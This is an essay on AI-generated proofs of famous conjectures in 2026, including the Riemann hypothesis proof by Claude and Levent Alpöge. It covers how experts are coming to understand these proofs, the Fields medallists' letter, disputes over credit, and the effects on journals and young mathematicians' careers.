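Most number theorists wanted more than confirmation of the hypothesis, because almost none of them had doubted it. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, told The New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Lean cannot determine whether Claude found either, because that depends on the ideas in the proof.

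### How far experts have understood the proof

According to Alpöge's note, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, the proof starts from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution and made each zero count many times. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero at x = 3 that counts twice. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

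Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating one with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To control the count of primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

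Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a multiple of 2^100 whose distance from zero is less than 2^100 must be zero. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, and this conflict leads to the exponent 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also connects the primes to elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − 2. This surprising link between areas is at least one of the two things Tao had hoped for.

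On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, working with Claude, published a version of the code with 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6 per cent. They also published a version of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read. Defector describes the shortest version as "golfing", programmers' term for squeezing code into as few lines as possible. The number of lines is therefore only a rough guide to how hard the proof is to understand.

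Other people turned the code into ordinary mathematical writing. One project's version ran to 1,687 pages and Bartosz Naskręcki's to 1,155. In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI tools to write an article in a few days, and Slijepčević says the article gives the proof a much clearer logical structure, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had predicted in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. It took less than two weeks to get it below 10,000.

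As of early December, experts can follow an outline, and Defector reports that Fields medallists are beginning to understand the proof. Maynard says no human fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much is a clever use of existing techniques. A good speaker could probably give Tao's talk, but would have to leave many of the questions unanswered.

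Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a second proof, more than 900 pages long, without AI. The draft still has gaps. If Masullo can close them, mathematicians will be able to compare the first proof with one whose author can explain all of it.

### Can understanding catch up?

Litt, who works at the University of Toronto, has said that people might fail to understand an AI proof either because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated to read in a lifetime. He said before the announcement that a proof that complicated would make mathematicians more confident in the Riemann hypothesis but would hardly change their lives. If a proof were only badly explained, many people would work to understand it with AI's help.

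The evidence so far puts Alpöge and Claude's proof in the first group. It shrank by 99.6 per cent in five days and has been outlined in 15 steps, which could not have happened if it were complicated all the way through. The Jacobian counterexample is even better evidence that understanding can come later, because people have since reached counterexamples by routes they can explain. There are also signs that ideas from AI proofs can spread. Alpöge's timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's release, so he found something there worth building on.

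AI has already done much of the explaining. Gao had the main idea for his paper on the Jacobian conjecture, but he used Claude to help with the proofs and the writing. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to become better than people at both finding and interpreting proofs, and says language models already patiently explain things he doesn't know. His prediction is a good answer to Kra's complaint about how AI proofs look today, since companies could train models to write clearly.

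It is a weaker answer to Tao and Thurston, who care about human understanding. As of about 1 December, nobody had independently reviewed the long AI-assisted accounts of the Riemann proof in full, so even their readers could not be sure that every explanation was right. AI can also build on a proof before people have understood it. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions, in a formal proof that assumes three theorems from the literature. The extension is useful mathematics, but it is not evidence that anyone understands the original.

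Keating wonders whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand a set of results. The comparison fits the Riemann proof well, since hundreds of experts, perhaps thousands, were trying to make sense of it by late November. Leo de Moura, the co-founder of Lean, thinks researchers can make progress by dividing such a proof into parts. About a hundred mathematicians did something similar over several decades when they classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in a proof spread over hundreds of journal articles.

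But in that project each part had an author who understood it when it appeared, whereas the Riemann team has to start from code that no one has ever fully understood. A large collaboration may also produce a hundred specialists who can each answer questions about one part of the proof. Mathematicians would then have to decide whether that passes Tao's test, or whether somebody must be able to explain how the parts fit together.

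## Is this a golden age or the end of human mathematics?

Ben Green's opening remark at the Royal Society allowed for both a golden age and the end of human mathematics, and Plus Maths used the choice between them as the headline of its report. An Irish Times column had already used the phrase "golden age" in August. Of the people known to have attended, Jon Keating made the clearest case for a golden age. Martin Hairer, who had signed the Fields medallists' letter of 11 September, and Ana Caraiani, a member of the Association for Human Mathematics, also attended, but press accounts do not report either of them arguing on stage that human mathematics is ending. The fullest versions of that argument come from the letter and from people who may not have attended.

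### The case for a golden age

According to Infobae, Keating said that AI could bring a golden age, provided the companies show their results in full. The press accounts leave out his reasons, but other mathematicians have given several.

AI is answering old questions. In a talk covered in February by Hackaday's *Yang-Hui He Presents To The Royal Institution About AI And Mathematics* (2026), Yang-Hui He said that AI had not solved any major open conjecture. Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős. By late November, AI companies were publishing major results within a day of each other. The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* reports that Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the 23rd, OpenAI released nine more papers on the 24th, and Google released six on the 25th.

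Valiant's conjecture, from 1979, implies that a quantity called the permanent has no shortcut comparable to the one for the determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full for a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. Computers can still calculate the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs allow a shortcut.

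Answers can also lead to new questions. One of OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled how fast matrix multiplication can get. The best possible exponent is 2.25, which OpenAI's October method had already reached. Many researchers had expected 2, and mathematicians can now ask why it is 2.25 instead. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Matthew Baker of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that his notebooks held dozens of problems that public models could not solve. He thought he could easily come up with harder ones if AI solved them.

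AI also lets more people do research, or do more of it. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that learning a technique from an unfamiliar field used to mean reading a 500-page textbook that might be irrelevant. AI now directs him to the results he needs, and he says he is more motivated to read them. A more extreme example is Cinna Davis, a 16-year-old who works on open conjectures with GPT-6.2 Astra. By 26 November her public catalogue had 168 entries, and Lean had checked the stated results of 87 of them, according to The Random Archivist. Some entries are only partial solutions, and the count doesn't measure their importance or how much she learned from them. But a school student could not have produced 87 checked results on open conjectures a year earlier.

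The benefits to other sciences are harder to demonstrate. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Number theory now protects secret messages, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* uses this example to argue that nobody can predict which pure mathematics will become useful. More theorems should therefore eventually lead to more applications. But those applications may take years to appear, so the theorems of 2026 are not yet evidence of a benefit. Neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the Riemann proof has an immediate practical use.

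Keating's condition matters to all of these reasons, because people cannot build on a proof they cannot see. His reading of OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function, which came with a 199-page paper, shows what full publication makes possible. According to Hindustan Times, he told The Economist that the proof used many ideas "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. Specialists could learn from this that familiar methods went much further than they had thought.

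The companies have only partly met the condition. OpenAI's committee withheld the written Yang–Mills proof for a month after the announcement, and Levent Alpöge published all the code for the Riemann hypothesis but not Claude's plain-language explanation. Keating was enthusiastic anyway. He called the October result "a colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", and said he was "nothing but in awe and excited" and wanted to understand it.

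### The Fields medallists' letter

The case for loss appeared three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Terence Tao, one of the 25 original signatories, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
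2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies solve problems to measure their models, and can get answers without this process.
4. If they produce answers in bulk, they use up the problems without developing the ideas, which could "destroy fertile ground".

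Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, does not accept that all mathematicians have the same goal. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from those who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means to that. He did not want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him.

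Gowers's objection gives optimists little reassurance, and he agrees that mathematics is in crisis. Once an AI has solved a problem, a mathematician who wants to understand the solution can still study the proof, but one who wanted to be the person to solve it no longer can.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding is relative and changes over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. But they have usually been able to ask someone who does, and there was no such person when Alpöge announced the Riemann proof.

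In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But universities and journals have rewarded results for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. He answers the complaint that the companies have different goals from mathematicians with "Well, of course". He thinks the complaint makes the profession look naive, especially as Tao had spent years encouraging colleagues to use AI. Tao had also appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, which he has since called "that infamous advertisement" (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Doğan has a good case that the medallists should have expected this, but the harm they describe could be just as real even if they were slow to notice it.

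The claim about fertile ground is the most important, and a story from Gowers's childhood helps to test it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive cubes never differ by another cube. He wrote down the first few cubes, the differences between neighbours, the differences between those, and so on:

```
1     8     27    64    125
   7     19    37    61
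      12    18    24
          6     6
```

Every number in the last row is 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Starting with fourth powers eventually gives a row of 24s, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers had not proved the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

Gowers tells the story to support the medallists, who emphasise how much people learn from problems they fail to solve. But Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Gowers did not know this, and he learned just as much. A solved problem can therefore still teach a student who does not look up the answer. The medallists' fear is better founded for research than for training, because professional researchers hear when someone has solved their problem and lose much of their reason to continue.

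Tao made the same complaint after the Riemann proof. According to The New Indian Express, he said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and compared the work to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. The Association for Human Mathematics said the announcement did not advance mathematical understanding by a single day, the French magazine Revue21 reported. Both were reasonable first reactions to a proof with 17 million lines of code, but they already look too pessimistic because experts can now follow an outline of it.

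The letter is less hostile to AI than some of the coverage suggests. Its signatories wrote that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology. Keating addresses his demand for full publication to the same people, and he and the medallists differ more in mood than in what they want the companies to do.

### The comparison with earlier tools

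The Economist, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, compared the letter to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people lazy about remembering, and also mentioned worries about ball-point pens and electronic calculators. Mathematicians kept doing mathematics after calculators arrived, but did their sums faster. The Economist found it hard to argue that more knowledge leaves humanity worse off.

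The article also gave evidence on the other side. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow of Columbia University and her colleagues found that people asked hard questions turned to search engines instead of trying to remember the answers. Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School found that people who often use AI tools tend to score lower on critical thinking. Neither study is about research mathematicians, and Gerlich's correlation could arise partly because people who think less critically rely on AI more.

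A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a calculator only does the sum someone gives it. A mathematician still has to decide which sum is worth doing and what to make of the answer. Claude did much more for the Riemann hypothesis, proposing the chain of theta lifts at the centre of the proof. Coda Story also treats AI as a different kind of disruption from earlier ones, among which it counts the abacus, the calculator and even the blackboard. A mathematician told its reporter that Claude had solved a problem within 30 minutes. He was relieved to be out of a dead end, but also "disconcerted by what this entity could do" so quickly.

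Still, some of the resistance may be ordinary professional caution. The mathematician Collas (2026) starts from William Thurston's view that mathematicians produce human understanding, and thinks this makes them conservative about new tools and ways of working.

### Hugo Duminil-Copin and the destroyed house

Hugo Duminil-Copin won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on the mathematics of phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature. He signed the September letter and illustrated its argument by saying that dropping someone on the summit of Mount Everest from the air is very different from climbing it.

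A month later, he found 16 problems from his own area in OpenAI's October release. "I cried and it woke up my daughter," he said, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*. He added, "They have annihilated my field of research." Revue21 reports that he said this on the radio station France Inter the day after the release.

By November, when he spoke to The Guardian, he had recovered. People naturally cry when their house is destroyed, he said, but they can build another that is just as beautiful. According to ot.gr, he hopes mathematicians will use the opportunity to go back to sharing knowledge with other scientists, teachers and the public. It is unclear whether he attended the London meeting.

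He also said that society will have to choose how much to value human identity. He sees a danger that people will lose their identity as beings who think. This danger extends well beyond mathematics, and he mentioned writing and critical thinking as also at stake. In his view, the companies want to prove that they can replace people because they have a product to sell, and their aims differ from society's.

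The image of the house works only if AI does not knock down the next one too. If Duminil-Copin moved to 16 harder problems in the same field, a stronger model might also solve those. The work he proposes instead is safer because its aim is for people to understand, which nobody can do for them, even if AI becomes a better explainer than any mathematician.

### Are the companies the real threat?

Nestor Guillen of New York University thinks the threat comes from AI companies, not AI itself. He told The Guardian that OpenAI and Anthropic are doing enormous damage to whole professions by extracting value from other people's talent and effort. He suspects they deliberately promote the idea that AI will replace people to raise their valuations. He fears that mathematicians will believe it and leave the field just when society needs their skills to understand and control AI.

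He compares AI proofs to new substances that scientists are rushing to study. Like Duminil-Copin, he does not expect human mathematics to disappear. He said people will go on solving problems, just as they will go on dancing and writing poetry.

Guillen is right that the companies caused much of the harm, but a good deal of it would have occurred even if a public laboratory had built the same models. Such a laboratory could have published every proof in full, cited earlier work properly and avoided problems that people were close to solving. That would have prevented much of what the medallists complained about, including the rush and the disputes over credit. But if the laboratory had used its models on open problems at all, it would sooner or later have solved the ones that Duminil-Copin was working on.

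His suspicion about their motives is plausible, but it is not evidence against the idea of replacement. Baker has no apparent stake in either company's valuation and is angry with both, yet he expects AI to overtake mathematicians in almost everything.

### How far AI will go

Jacob Tsimerman made the best-known forecast in July, when he said that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work. Some colleagues thought that AI would never build theories well. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people had first said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could solve contest problems but would never do research.

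Baker made a similar forecast in September. He thinks AI will soon be as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive, and probably much more so. A colleague, Mohammad Ghomi, had reminded him of a story by the Persian poet Rumi, in which a poor man in the desert finds a puddle of rainwater and carries a jug of it to the caliph in Baghdad. The caliph fills the jug with gold, but also has someone show the man the Tigris flowing behind the palace.

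Other mathematicians expected people to keep the most interesting work. In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, Jordan Ellenberg compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball, saying they would reclassify whatever computers learned to do as mere computation and move on. Yu Deng similarly said in July that mathematicians would keep redefining what counted as a technical detail. The Stanford Daily reported that speakers at the Stanford symposium in May roughly agreed that choosing concepts, understanding proofs and deciding which questions matter remained human work.

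Much of this is already out of date. It is hard to call Claude's chain of theta lifts a technical detail. Even people who expected rapid progress guessed too late. In October, Tao thought that the Riemann hypothesis would probably not be solved before 2050, but it was solved the next month. In September, Richard Schwartz of Brown University had published a dystopian short story in which AI proves the hypothesis in 2035. The influencer who wrote the final prompt announces the proof in a tweet and admits to understanding none of it.

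The main open question is whether AI can build theory, which means inventing concepts that make new questions possible, as negative numbers did for subtracting three from two. Experts have not yet decided whether the Riemann proof contains any new theory. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October result, but those may not amount to a new theory.

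So Tsimerman's forecast has largely come true for proving theorems, but not yet for everything professional mathematicians do. His argument about moving goalposts is a reason to expect the rest of the forecast to come true, though it would be stronger if AI had already produced a theory that mathematicians wanted to adopt.

Baker points out that mathematicians also find good definitions, create theories and connect different subjects. He predicts that this work will protect them from AI only temporarily, since it is creative too, but he expects people to remain an important part of research "for a while, at least". He is also cautiously optimistic because people still play chess even though computers play it better. According to Mint, Richard Borcherds, a British Fields medallist, makes the same comparison and admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does.

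### Whether open questions will run out

Tao has warned that AI companies are mining good open problems in "a non-renewable fashion" and that such problems could become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). He repeated the warning in September. Baker, who has notebooks full of problems, expects no shortage. He adds that there will always be problems no AI can solve, which he calls "in some sense, an actual theorem of Gödel".

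Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within the system. Mathematics will therefore never be complete. But the theorem limits people who work from those axioms as much as it limits machines, so it does not show that any problems can be solved only by people. It also does not imply that the statements left over are interesting.

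Tao and Baker are partly talking about different things. Anyone can write down an unsolved problem by asking about larger numbers or more dimensions. Tao is worried about fruitful problems, which lead the people who work on them to new ideas. A fruitful problem has to be too hard for existing methods but close enough to them that people can make progress. Mathematicians often find out which problems are fruitful only after decades of trying to solve them.

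The results of 2026 include some evidence for both possibilities. People explained and extended the Jacobian counterexample within days, which suggests that an AI's answer can make a subject livelier. But if models can solve a new problem within hours of someone posing it, people may never have time to discover whether it was fruitful. A good test would be whether, in a few years, mathematicians still find questions they want to work on in the fields that AI affected most in October.

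### Disagreements about values

Tao said at the July congress that more evidence would not settle everything, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon succeed at a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks. Mathematicians would then have to think about their goals and values, and why they do mathematics at all.

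Nguyen and Naomi Sweeting of MIT could agree on every forecast and still give opposite answers. Nguyen compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took enormous intellectual effort and now takes a satellite receiver. Nobody misses the old difficulty, and he thinks mathematicians should likewise be curious about what lies beyond the problems AI has solved. Sweeting, one of the first members of the Association for Human Mathematics, values the difficulty itself. She told Revue21 that the essence of mathematics is banging your head against a wall for months, and that she wants to understand how to reach an answer more than she wants the answer.

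The comparison with longitude suits people who need a result for something else, as sailors did when they calculated their position. It suits pure mathematics less well, because many people chose the subject for the experience that Sweeting describes.

Josephine Yu, a colleague of Baker's, values mathematics as a conversation between people over hundreds of years. She said she would not buy an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band, but she understands that many people would. Even if every AI proof is correct and beautifully explained, she still loses the conversation between people, so better models cannot make up for that loss.

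Some mathematicians want to protect these values by keeping AI out of mathematics. Windows on Theory quotes the mathematician Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and replies that this is impossible for anyone who cares about applications. Avoiding AI has also become awkward in pure mathematics, where a number theorist who avoided it completely would have to keep treating the Riemann hypothesis as unproved.

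Baker told Yu that he shared her grief, but that nobody was asking mathematicians whether the trade was a good one. He said AI was here and they would have to adapt. Duminil-Copin and the other medallists think there is still a choice to make, although they do not claim that mathematicians will make it.

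## What becomes of credit, journals and young mathematicians?

Mathematicians without permanent posts have the most to lose. In September Baker wrote that students and untenured researchers were understandably "freaking out". The Royal Society's summary note lists their position among the subjects of the London meeting, along with recognition and publishing. But the participants quoted by Infobae and Hindustan Times are all senior, and neither outlet names a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who spoke.

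According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, The Guardian reported in late November, a month after the meeting, that younger researchers are the most worried and that mathematicians need to radically rethink how they evaluate one another. This was the newspaper's judgement, and there is no record of the meeting reaching it.

### How a career has worked

A research career usually starts with a doctoral problem. The supervisor looks for an unanswered question that a student can probably solve in three or four years. AI models can now answer many such questions first. This year a project called First Proof tested models on unpublished research problems, and expert mathematicians graded the answers. The best models solved a handful in February, about two-thirds in June and 90 per cent in October, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?* A student who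 started in 2025 may see a model solve the problem before the thesis is finished. A student could also ask a model for the solution and never learn what the problem was meant to teach.

The thesis then becomes one or more papers. Employers have treated papers as evidence that their authors understand the subject, because finding a proof used to require that understanding. This is no longer true, since Levent Alpöge has published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he did not fully understand. One respondent to the survey *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asks how hiring committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

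Credit for a theorem goes to whoever publishes a proof first. Someone who finds the same proof a month later gets little, even after years of independent work. This harsh rule was tolerable when mathematicians competed only with other people. But a company can now put thousands of AI agents on a problem within days of hearing a rumour, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

Journals help people judge work outside their own field. A hiring committee may have no member who can follow a candidate's papers, so it looks at which journals published them. The leading journals accept only results that referees consider correct, new and important, and difficulty counts in a paper's favour. Referees can still judge the theorem, but a committee can now infer much less from its difficulty about the person who submitted it. Review often takes a year or more, and a model may improve on the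 result in that time.

Most mathematicians hold one or more temporary posts before they get a permanent one, and every application relies on papers, journals and letters of recommendation. AI undermines the letters least, because a supervisor who has talked to a student every week for four years knows what the student understands. But letters carry more weight when the supervisor is famous, which is one reason to share another survey respondent's worry about "how maths will remain meritocratic".

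### The prime gaps case

Julia Stadlmann, a young number theorist working on the gaps between prime numbers, met several of these problems in a single week. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It is easier to show that infinitely many pairs differ by no more than some fixed limit. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved this for a limit of 70 million. By 2014 other mathematicians had reduced the limit to 246, where it stayed for twelve years, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026).

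The proofs that led to 246 work with patterns of numbers. The pattern 0, 2, 6 can slide along the number line to give 5, 7, 11, then 6, 8, 12. If infinitely many positions contain at least two primes, then gaps of 6 or less occur infinitely often, because 6 is the width of the pattern. Some patterns are unsuitable. With 0, 2, 4, for example, one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. Longer patterns have more chances to contain two primes, but they are wider. The old record used 50 numbers, and the narrowest suitable pattern of 50 has a width of 246. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, Stadlmann (2026) made the method work with 49 numbers, which brings the width down to 240.

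The method depends on how evenly primes are spread among the remainders when you divide them by a given number. An older theorem covers all divisors up to a certain size. Newer results in the style of Zhang's cover larger divisors, but only those whose prime factors are all small. The proof of 246 used only the older theorem. Stadlmann combined the two, which required proving more flexible versions of the newer results.

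She knew her method could go further. Reducing the pattern by one number is the smallest possible improvement, and she had achieved it with simpler polynomials than the earlier team needed. The calculations took days and a lot of computer memory, so she stopped at 240, citing "limited resources and limited time". Chip.pl reports that she had worked on the combination for about two years and published at the end of August partly because of rumours that OpenAI was working on something similar.

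Within three days, researchers at the company Axiom had put Stadlmann's ideas into their automated theorem-proving system and reached 212. According to Chip.pl, mathematicians think that is close to what she could have achieved with more time and computing power. OpenAI then announced 186, found with GPT-6 Astra. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, put OpenAI's announcement only an hour or two after Axiom's. They also quote a note accompanying OpenAI's Lean files, according to which no independent person had reviewed what the formal statements mean. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the social network Mastodon, agreed that the episode was an "unedifying spectacle". According to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, Terence Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future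 of mathematics.

Mathematicians in this field have quickly improved on each other's results before. After Zhang's announcement in 2013, James Maynard, who had only just finished his doctorate, found a different method that gave a limit of 600. An open online collaboration called Polymath then used his method to reach 246. This work made Maynard well known and helped him win a Fields Medal. In 2026 the follow-up took days and companies set the new records, so Stadlmann lost the chance to write the obvious next paper. Specialists can see from the papers that she had the idea of combining the methods, but anyone who compares only the numbers will see a record that lasted three days.

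It is not clear that her work prompted OpenAI's. The company was already studying large gaps between primes, and the known rumour, which reached her, was about OpenAI. But the Hacker News commenters point out that OpenAI's paper lists hers as "forthcoming", so someone at OpenAI probably knew about it before it appeared. Axiom did use her ideas, but this broke no rule, since mathematicians publish ideas so that others can use them.

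### The incentive to keep ideas secret

A week later, Tao responded to the Navier–Stokes announcement by warning that a rumour alone could now lead AI companies to go after a problem and solve it. Willison quotes him as adding that if mathematicians responded by keeping promising directions to themselves, it "would reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

A mathematician who described a half-finished idea in a seminar used to benefit, because colleagues spotted mistakes and suggested techniques, and most of them left the speaker time to finish. Now anyone who hears the talk can ask a model that evening to finish the work. Each person is therefore safer keeping quiet, even though everyone learns less if they all do. Students are in the worst position, because they need the most advice and have no reputation to help them claim an idea that someone else finishes.

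Some mathematicians kept their work secret long before AI. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years without telling most of his colleagues. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, spent almost twelve years on the Riemann hypothesis and hid his manuscript for fear that someone would publish first, according to inSüdthüringen's *Einen Tag nach Börsengang*. He eventually showed it to Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had been checking it for months when Alpöge and Claude's proof appeared. Masullo and Conrad had planned to spend another year on the remaining errors, but they released the 940 pages then.

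Secrecy did not protect Masullo's priority, because Claude did not need his ideas and the Riemann hypothesis was already a target for every AI company. Hiding an idea works better when the problem is obscure, or when the idea is what makes the problem solvable, as Stadlmann's was. So mathematicians have the strongest reason to hide the kind of new direction that Tao wants them to share.

### Judging people instead of papers

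Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematics should give up what they call its "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on being first to a result and on a list of publications. They want universities to look for understanding, judgement, vision and the ability to communicate. Hiring committees and doctoral programmes would rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. Papers would still count but no longer be decisive on their own.

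Tao has similar ideas about training. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao says young mathematicians may lose years of work to the rush of AI results. He and other mathematicians want more human-centred training and stronger oral defences, in which doctoral students answer questions about their theses. They also want students to use AI more for creative work and for finding new patterns.

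An oral examination can reveal that a candidate does not understand a proof, which a written paper can now hide. An examiner could ask a candidate whose thesis is on prime gaps why the pattern 0, 2, 4 is useless. Anyone who understood the method would know at once, but someone who had copied a model's proof might not. Doctoral candidates in Britain already face a long private examination, normally with an examiner from another university. Many American defences are closer to a formality, so the proposal would change more in the United States.

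The main difficulty is time. If 300 people apply for a post and three examiners spend an hour with each, that takes 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one person. A committee that examines only 15 people needs 45 hours, but it will probably choose them by their papers and letters, so most candidates would still be rejected on those grounds. Harvard CMSA, which also recommends changes to review and hiring, acknowledges that many of them "may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty". The burden of these conversations seems unlikely to be temporary, since each will take as long next year as it does this year.

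Oral assessment also favours people who think quickly, speak confidently and are fluent in the examiners' language. Talks favour those whose supervisors can get them invited. Papers have the same biases to a lesser degree, because an unknown author can send one to a journal from anywhere. When Zhang submitted his theorem on prime gaps, he was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties. He would probably have gone unnoticed in a system based on mentoring and invited talks.

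Candidates would try to game the new system too. They could rehearse with a model that asks them hundreds of likely questions, though someone who practises until they can handle unfamiliar ones has learned the subject. Cheating in online examinations is a greater danger, because a candidate could read a model's answers off a second screen. Examining people in person prevents this but adds travel costs, which the poorest candidates and departments would find hardest to pay.

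Other proposals would reward different work. Timothy Gowers suggested in July that people who explain and connect machine results should get more credit than those who generate them, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Digesting proofs would then count towards a career. But models can also write explanations, so a committee that counted expository papers would soon have the same problem as one that counts theorems. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Koberda and Kontorovich argue that universities will want people who have contributed to human understanding and can communicate mathematics, including mathematics created by AI. They estimate that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years of hard work, and prompting a model cannot shorten that time.

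The Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues for giving less weight to the volume of results and more to the judgement needed to decide which questions matter. That is a sensible way to choose a professor with a thirty-year record, but it is much harder to apply to a 27-year-old, because it may take a decade to tell whether they chose good questions.

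In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Weinreich goes furthest, urging departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Nobody has a reliable way to check that a paper is AI-free, so the policy would reward people for concealing their use of AI. Honest candidates would lose the advantage by admitting to a single query.

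No examination can resolve the disagreement underlying these proposals. Baker doubts that mathematicians agree on what they are valued for, and asks whether their goal is to foster human understanding or to discover new mathematics. A university that wants understanding should hire the candidate who answers questions well, but one that wants discoveries might do better with someone who gets excellent results from AI and explains them badly. Koberda and Kontorovich treat their view partly as a prediction, since the next few rounds of hiring will show what committees reward.

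### What journals have changed

The London Mathematical Society's journal policy, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allows authors to use AI, but they must name the tool and describe how they used it, whether for ideas, calculations, proofs or improving the language. They cannot list an AI as an author, because it cannot be accountable for the work. They must take full responsibility for the article, check its accuracy, and confirm that the tool's terms do not claim ownership of their content or limit its use.

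The rules for referees are stricter. It is misconduct for a referee to upload a manuscript in any form to an AI tool, or for an editor to do so for review. Referees and editors may use AI only to polish comments they have already written, and referees must declare it. The ban keeps unpublished work away from AI companies, which matters more after the Navier–Stokes dispute. But it also stops referees from using AI to check papers written with its help.

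The Society's rules don't require authors to understand their proofs. Someone with a long, correct Lean proof from a model could comply with all of the rules by declaring the model, checking the file and accepting responsibility. The Society also supports publishing computer-aided proofs, under guidance that the London Mathematical Society last updated in November 2024. AGMAI sets a higher standard, that authors should understand the argument themselves. A journal could enforce this by having referees question authors in a live conversation, but that would take still more expert time.

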